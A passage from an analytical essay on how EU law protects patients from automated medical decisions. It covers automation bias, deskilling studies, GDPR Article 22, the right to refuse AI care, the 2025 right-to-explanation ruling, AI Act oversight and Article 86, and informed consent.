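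Training is the usual remedy proposed for automation bias. Van Kolfschooten cites the argument that education about the uses and limits of AI can reduce this bias. She also cites Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, who want developers to test medical AI with users in settings that resemble real practice, to find problems early and address them in the instructions. She concludes that professionals with adequate AI skills can be a safeguard, especially for tools with lower levels of automation, such as diagnostic software.

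A trial from Pakistan suggests that much of the problem remains after training. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including practice in judging a model's output critically. Half received ordinary advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The group given the errors had diagnostic scores about 14 percentage points lower. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may well have helped.

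Van Kolfschooten also fears that doctors who rely on software will lose the expertise they need to intervene, or the confidence to give a definite diagnosis. This was mostly a prediction when she wrote. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) have since published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They examined only colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without the AI, 795 before its introduction and 648 after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was observational, and a heavier workload or a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Still, a drop of six percentage points within months is large enough to take seriously, because these doctors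 would have to intervene.

Van Kolfschooten points out that even a skilled surgeon may be unable to take over some procedures by hand, such as robotic microsurgery on tumours, because of the precision they require. She adds that uncertainty about liability and fear of lawsuits may discourage doctors from challenging an automated decision. The incentives depend on national law. A doctor who wrongly overrules the software has gone against better advice that is on record, while one who follows it can blame the software, which is the shift of responsibility the original rule was meant to prevent.

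### Too late, and not instead

Human intervention may come too late even when the reviewer is skilled and confident. Van Kolfschooten describes it as coming at the end of the process, when a person confirms or changes what the software decided. By then, a surgical robot may have cut in the wrong place, an insulin system may have given a harmful dose, or a wrong all-clear may have delayed treatment for months. She thinks patients would benefit more from earlier intervention, while other options are still open.

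In her examples, nobody can usefully review an insulin dose after it is delivered, but a refused appointment or a choice of cancer drug can wait a few days for review. The right to human intervention is therefore most useful for decisions that take effect slowly. For devices that act on the body immediately, protection has to come from limits on the device and from people who can stop it.

Article 22(3) also gives patients no right to a human decision instead of an automated one. A patient can ask an oncologist to reconsider the software's choice of drug, but the software has already processed the patient's records, so human intervention is no remedy for a patient who objects to the processing itself.

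### Refusal with an alternative

Bioethicists have proposed a right that would fill this gap. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that patients should be able to withdraw from both. They give three reasons: the physician's role in helping patients form and act on their own values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and rational concern about the systems' future effects on society. The last reason is unusual because it would let patients refuse a tool even when it would benefit them.

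Van Kolfschooten's *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (2024), a preprint later published in the journal Digital Society, builds on their proposal. Patients could refuse "while having access to a non- or less-automated alternative treatment", an alternative that Article 22 does not provide.

Van Kolfschooten's charter adds five new rights to the core rights that member states already share. Under the heading of autonomy, it lists a right to meaningful human contact alongside the right to refuse. The Dutch Rathenau Institute had already proposed a right to such contact, and the idea often comes up in debates about care robots for older people. Pairing the two rights makes sense given the evidence on error checking, because a hospital could honour the right to contact with staff who talk to patients, listen and explain, whether or not they can outperform the software.

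Van Kolfschooten thinks an EU regulation would be best in the long run, but she suggests starting with a Council recommendation because of the political climate. A recommendation would not be binding, although courts could use it to interpret existing rights. The charter would also apply to member states only when they implement EU law. For now, a patient could cite it to a hospital but could not enforce it.

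There is good evidence that people want such a choice. In the focus groups of *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, participants wanted to be able to opt out and to correct the AI if they thought it was wrong. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a British study of AI in a clinical pathway, notes that patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. But it is uncertain whether they can stop a laboratory from analysing their tissue slides with AI, because professionals have traditionally chosen the tests.

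The main objection to letting patients refuse AI is the cost to hospitals. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, an article on large language models in hospitals, finds refusal most convincing when the AI threatens privacy, confidentiality, meaningful oversight or equitable care. It finds claims that would force a hospital to maintain parallel staff or workflows "less compelling", and would weigh them against safety, fairness and resources. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* raises the opposite concern, that refusal is meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists.

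Both points are right, and how far they conflict depends on how many patients refuse a decision made by software alone. Suppose that in the skin clinic, software alone clears 800 patients and a dermatologist needs three minutes per image. Reviewing the images of those who refuse takes a dermatologist two hours if 40 patients refuse and 20 hours if 400 do. In the second case, patients with borderline lesions, who need the dermatologist most, wait longer. The clinic can handle a small number of refusals as long as it still employs people who can assess the images.

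That condition may not last. A respondent to the survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* asked what refusal would mean if AI reporting of scans became normal and humans became "deskilled or not available". Today the alternative to AI is often the old way of working. Once a hospital has stopped training people for that, keeping the alternative would mean paying for a whole service that few patients use. The results might also be worse than the AI's, and the hospital would then have to tell patients this before they refuse.

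Van Kolfschooten's phrase "less-automated" suggests a partial solution. The dermatologist could diagnose the lesion before looking at the label, which would take a few minutes and not require a second service. This would satisfy patients who want a human judgement, but not those who want no AI to process their data. A right limited in this way, with exceptions for emergencies and for care that no human can provide, seems defensible. An unconditional right to AI-free treatment would take too much from other patients. Ploug himself now asks for something narrower in one respect. *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* (2025), a press release on a commentary by Ploug and colleagues, lists rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent and to a second opinion. The only right of refusal it mentions is for diagnosis or screening based on publicly available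 data without consent.

### Oversight without a patient's request

The AI Act addresses the problem by placing duties on manufacturers and hospitals. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements resemble the EDPB's criteria but also refer directly to automation bias, which those criteria leave out.

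A hospital that complies with the AI Act may still be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR. A nurse who monitors a triage system and can switch it off may satisfy the Act's oversight duty without looking at any individual decision, so each decision could still be solely automated. The AI Act also gives patients no right to ask the overseer to intervene.

The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in June 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an implementation timeline updated in October. The rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage.

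The EU could also narrow the duty before it applies. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the device rules that would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's Annex I. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply unless the Commission reintroduced specific ones. The negotiators on the AI Act amendments rejected this move in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But the device reform is still going through Parliament. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal when it voted on 3 December. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies and has an interest in more testing, warned that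 exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk.

Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, treats AI in healthcare as support for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and leaves the decision to medical professionals in every case. Patients also have a right to know that AI is being used. The law is stricter on full automation than the GDPR, which allows a clinic to let software decide alone if the patient explicitly consents. Italy's restriction could conflict with EU law because, as van Kolfschooten points out in her charter article, member states generally cannot add rules that obstruct the market for AI systems that comply with the AI Act. But the restriction concerns how doctors practise, so it should be easier to defend than a ban on a product.

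However, the Italian article does not define how thorough the doctor's review must be. A dermatologist who clicks "confirm" 800 times a day has formally made 800 decisions, and a patient who wants to show that the doctor did not really decide faces the same problem of proof as under Article 22. The law also does not give patients a right to care without AI.

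## Consent, contest and explanation for patients

### Two kinds of consent

Health law and data protection law both require consent, but for different things. Under health law, informed consent is a condition of treatment. Van Kolfschooten writes that the health professional must discuss the benefits and risks, the alternatives and the consequences of the patient's choice. The professional also has to judge how much to tell each patient, since too much information can be as unhelpful as too little.

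Explicit consent under the GDPR concerns the use of data. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the patient must state it expressly. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data. For example, a health authority can collect data on infectious diseases without consent because a public interest justifies it.

A hospital can have a patient's informed consent to medical care without their consent to an automated decision, or the reverse. A cancer patient may agree to a drug after a long talk with an oncologist without ever agreeing to let software alone choose it. Another patient may accept a software-only diagnosis in an online form without anyone explaining the alternatives.

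Van Kolfschooten doubts that explicit consent protects patients, and concludes that consent to data processing is in many cases a mere box-ticking exercise. Patients depend on their doctors, so they may not feel free to refuse. They often have to accept data processing to get adequate treatment, because the GDPR, unlike informed consent, does not guarantee an alternative. They also receive too much information, stop paying attention after repeated consent requests, and may be unable to understand complex tools such as precision medicine software.

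These are good reasons to distrust a signed form, but they also weaken the hospital's legal position. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, which van Kolfschooten says requires a "real choice". If a clinic tells patients to accept a software-only diagnosis or go elsewhere, their consent may well be invalid. The clinic then has no exception to rely on unless a law authorises the automation.

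A court that adopted Van Kolfschooten's health-conformant reading could hold that a patient's explicit consent is freely given only if the clinic also offered a decision made by a human. The clinic could then involve a clinician in every decision, but it could not offer only fully automated ones. She does not draw this conclusion, although it would provide part of the alternative she finds missing from Article 22.

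### What Article 22(4) allows

Consent matters more in medicine than in banking because of Article 22(4). A fully automated decision must fit one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). If it uses health data, the hospital also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest based in law, which are two of the grounds in Article 9(2) for using such data.

In ordinary care, hospitals can use a different legal ground, which covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. It allows a hospital to store an X-ray and run software on it, but not to let the software decide alone.

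| Ground in Article 9(2) | Can the hospital use health data? | Can software alone make a significant decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent (a) | Yes | Yes, with safeguards |
| Substantial public interest, based in law (g) | Yes | Yes, with safeguards, if paragraph 2 is also met |
| Vital interests of a patient who cannot consent (c) | Yes | No |
| Diagnosis, care and treatment (h) | Yes | No |
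| Public health (i) | Yes | No |
| Research (j) | Yes | No |

The rule is strict in emergencies. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so a hospital that wanted software alone to choose the treatment would need a law that allows it. Pruski notes that, under Recital 71, such automated processing "should not concern a child". Taken literally, this could rule out an AI system that doses a ten-year-old's insulin on its own. But the recital is not binding, and its drafters are very unlikely to have been thinking of insulin dosing.

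Van Kolfschooten gives two different summaries of Article 22(4). When she introduces Article 22, she names explicit consent and public interest, which is close to the text but omits that the public interest must be substantial. At the start of her section on safeguards, she instead requires a valid legal ground for using the data plus one of the three options from paragraph 2 (contractual necessity, authorisation by law or explicit consent). Under this version, a private clinic could rely on the ordinary legal ground for using data in care, together with its contract, to automate its decisions without asking the patient. Paragraph 4 forbids this. Her earlier summary is the right one, and it also suits her argument better because it gives patients more protection.

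If a national law authorises the automated decision, the patient may have weaker safeguards, because that law, rather than Article 22(3), sets them. Recital 71 says they should include human intervention and an explanation "in any case", but a legislature could still choose different ones and leave a court to decide whether they are enough.

### Expressing a view and contesting the decision

The right to express a point of view is the weakest of the safeguards in Article 22(3). Van Kolfschooten points out that neither the software nor the staff have to act on what the patient says. She still sees some value in the right, because a hospital has to set up a way for patients to submit comments and may then consider them.

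Contesting a decision goes further than asking for human intervention because the patient wants a different outcome, not just somebody to look at the case. Van Kolfschooten adds that the right to contest does not seem to require a human, so a hospital might settle disputes automatically. That would be of little use if the hospital reran the same software. However, Article 22(3) grants both rights, so a patient can contest the decision and ask for a human to consider the challenge.

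How well patients can contest an automated decision depends on what they know about it. Suppose an AI insulin system mistakes the wearer's hand gestures for eating and gives a dose for a meal that never happened, and the wearer's blood sugar drops. Without a record, the wearer knows only that something went wrong. If the system logs the grounds for each dose, as van Kolfschooten suggests, the wearer can see that it registered a meal at ten past one and can point out the mistake. The wearer can't undo the dose, but someone can correct the gesture detection before the next one.

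The log would help less if the system had detected a real meal but calculated the wrong dose. The wearer would then need to know how the system calculates doses from meals, and lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR entitles people to this kind of information.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The articles of the GDPR do not mention a "right to explanation", and only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to tell people about automated decision-making when obtaining their personal data, and Article 15 lets people request the information later. Under all three articles, this includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

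Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi accept only a very restrictive version of the right to an explanation, according to van Kolfschooten. Pruski reports that they argue a recital is not binding, so there is no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. Pruski concludes from the debate that patients may be entitled only to a broad account of how the AI works. A cancer patient could then learn how the software compares drugs in general, but not why it chose a particular drug for them. Pruski thinks this broad account is more feasible in a clinic and probably more desirable.

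Goodman and Flaxman derive a solid right to explanation from the words "meaningful information about the logic involved". Selbst and Powles argue for a functional and flexible right, which should enable people to exercise their autonomy and, for example, contest a decision. Edwards and Veale argue that even if the right existed, it would be an empty promise because controllers would have great difficulty giving people meaningful explanations.

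Van Kolfschooten did not take a firm side, but in 2024 she thought the lack of judicial clarification might undermine the right. She wrote that without a uniform interpretation, Articles 13 and 14 would not contribute substantially to protecting health privacy.

### The 2025 ruling

The clarification came about six months later, in another case about credit. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. It refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets.

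The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover both how the automated decision-making works and the result in the person's own case. Much like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned that people cannot effectively express a view or contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the information must be good enough for them to do so. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret a binding article, which largely answers the objection that the recital itself is not binding.

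The controller has to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

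If a controller believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

### What a hospital would have to explain

The ruling concerns credit, but Article 15 applies equally to a hospital that makes decisions covered by Article 22. Suppose the private clinic whose software alone decides who gets an urgent appointment requires 50 points and refuses a patient with 44. The form adds ten points for bleeding "today", but the patient answered no because the bleeding had stopped the night before.

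The clinic would have to explain which answers counted, and could add that a yes to the question about bleeding would have led to an urgent appointment. Saying that it had considered all the symptoms, or sending the patient its scoring formula, would not be enough. With that explanation, the patient could contest the refusal with a relevant fact, and the clinic might notice that its form is badly worded.

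Image software is much harder to explain. A skin cancer classifier may have no variable that corresponds to "bleeding", and a clinic cannot usefully tell a patient that different pixels would have produced a different label. Van Kolfschooten notes that highlighted images do not necessarily give people the understanding they need, and in the Jabbour study they did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions. Edwards and Veale's doubt is therefore still reasonable as a point about technology, but the hospital now bears the legal risk, so it should not let a system it cannot explain decide alone.

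Hospitals also buy much of their software from companies that may regard its workings as trade secrets. A hospital can explain those workings to an authority or a court only if it has the information itself, so hospitals would be wise to secure access in the purchase contract.

Even a good explanation may leave out the software's error rates, which can be what a patient most needs to know. The Court required an account of how the controller reached its result and did not mention error rates. A Black patient given an all-clear could learn which data the software used without learning that it misses more cancers on dark skin. The higher chance of a missed cancer is a risk of the procedure, so disclosing it falls more naturally under informed consent.

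The right is also slow to enforce. CK won a final court decision in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. This delay weakens van Kolfschooten's argument that the GDPR can spare patients lengthy legal procedures, and a patient with a suspicious lesion would do better to get a second opinion.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The 2025 ruling does not help patients whose doctors genuinely review the software's output, because the doctors' decisions are not solely automated. The AI Act's right to explanation could help some of these patients. Van Kolfschooten writes that this right "explicitly excludes" decisions made with AI medical devices, but the Act contains no explicit exclusion.

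According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer, such as a hospital, bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. If a decision significantly affects people in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article excludes one Annex III category, critical infrastructure, and does not mention medical devices.

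Medical devices are missing because the Act deals with them in Annex I. The Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Annex I*, lists the EU regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics among the product laws. Skin cancer software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device therefore falls outside Article 86. Van Kolfschooten's conclusion is right for most diagnostic tools, though the exclusion is indirect.

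But Annex III does include some healthcare uses. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, lists systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments without making a clinical assessment, and systems that influence whether someone gets access to healthcare or qualifies for preventive screening. The two annexes can overlap. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes the Commission's draft, under which emergency triage systems may qualify as medical devices. The 2026 amendments to the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also provide for systems that fall under both annexes. A triage tool can therefore be a medical device and still be subject to Article 86.

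The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a nurse treats a triage score as one factor among several, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions probably do not apply, but the patient could still ask for an explanation under the AI Act. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so the research programme AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only where the GDPR does not give people an explanation.

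For now, patients can do little with Article 86. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The pending reform of the device rules could also narrow its scope. If the EU moves medical devices to Section B of Annex I, only a few provisions of the Act, not including Article 86, will apply to them. Even a triage tool might then fall outside Article 86 if it is a medical device.

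### Does informed consent need to change?

Van Kolfschooten considers informed consent a much stronger right than the GDPR's right to explanation. National courts and the European Court of Human Rights have established its core elements, and hospitals have procedures to make sure patients understand. Patients must also receive information about alternatives and have access to their medical file. The gap has narrowed since the 2025 ruling, but informed consent still has the advantage of coming before treatment and applying whether or not a human made the decision. Its weakness is uncertainty about whether doctors have to mention AI.

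Pruski argues that AI requires no change in consent practice. The argument relies mainly on UK law, where the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* requires doctors to disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Pruski therefore considers the use of AI irrelevant in itself. It is unclear whether a robot that operated with the same risks as a surgeon would count as a different treatment option. Pruski would rather protect patients by evaluating and regulating the technology than by making consent more burdensome.

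The two positions overlap. A known weakness on dark skin would be a material risk under Pruski's test, so the doctor would have to disclose it to the patients concerned. Pruski also accepts that patients have to know when software decides without meaningful human input. The positions differ on assisting tools that add no particular risk. Pruski's argument about these tools is a persuasive account of what the law requires, at least in the UK, but it does little for patients who object to AI for reasons other than risk, such as privacy.

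One of Pruski's own examples supports telling patients when software replaces a doctor. A patient who consents to surgery can assume that a qualified practitioner will perform it, and may have a claim for battery if a trained vet operates instead, even if the surgery goes perfectly. Patients probably make a similar assumption about a clinic's diagnosis. But Pruski expects that AI may gain a status that justifies using it without explicit consent.

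Hospitals rarely tell patients when AI contributes materially to a finding, according to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 review. Most patients seem to want to know. In *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, Briody, Singh and colleagues found that 96% of respondents at one centre wanted to know if AI had interpreted their images, although the questionnaire was voluntary and may have attracted people with strong views. Radiologists are more divided. In the interviews for *From resistance to reliance*, 10 of 18 thought patients should know and be able to consent, while five saw no need for disclosure if a radiologist reviews the results.

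*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an article on British practice, cites a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. The article recommends labelling AI-generated reports and letting patients opt out of autonomous reporting.

Van Kolfschooten returned to the subject in an opinion piece that European Radiology published on 13 January 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *How can radiology protect patients' rights in era of AI?*, she says radiologists have a legal as well as a professional obligation to put patients' rights first. She warns that AI can make it hard for radiologists to explain a diagnosis, and that patients lose the chance to make an informed decision if staff accept its output without explanation or oversight. She repeats her call for a charter of digital patients' rights, and also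 asks for better education and for professional guidelines on AI in radiology. AuntMinnieEurope's account mentions no proposal for a specific duty to tell each patient about AI, so the guidelines would have to settle what radiologists say and when.

She also relies on the AI Act's AI literacy requirement, which she thinks includes understanding the risks to patients. Lawmakers have since softened that requirement. Under amendments in force since July 2026, hospitals must support the development of their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

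*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* argues, against Pruski, that consent procedures must change. Guidelines could build on its procedure. Patients would hear one sentence about the AI, then a 30-second summary of its purpose and limits, with more detail available online. Staff would check that patients had understood and offer a review by a human without the AI. This should take 60 to 90 seconds in total. For the skin clinic's 1,000 patients, 90 seconds each comes to 25 hours of staff time. The clinic could reduce that time by giving everyone the single sentence and reserving the full conversation for patients whose diagnosis no doctor will review.
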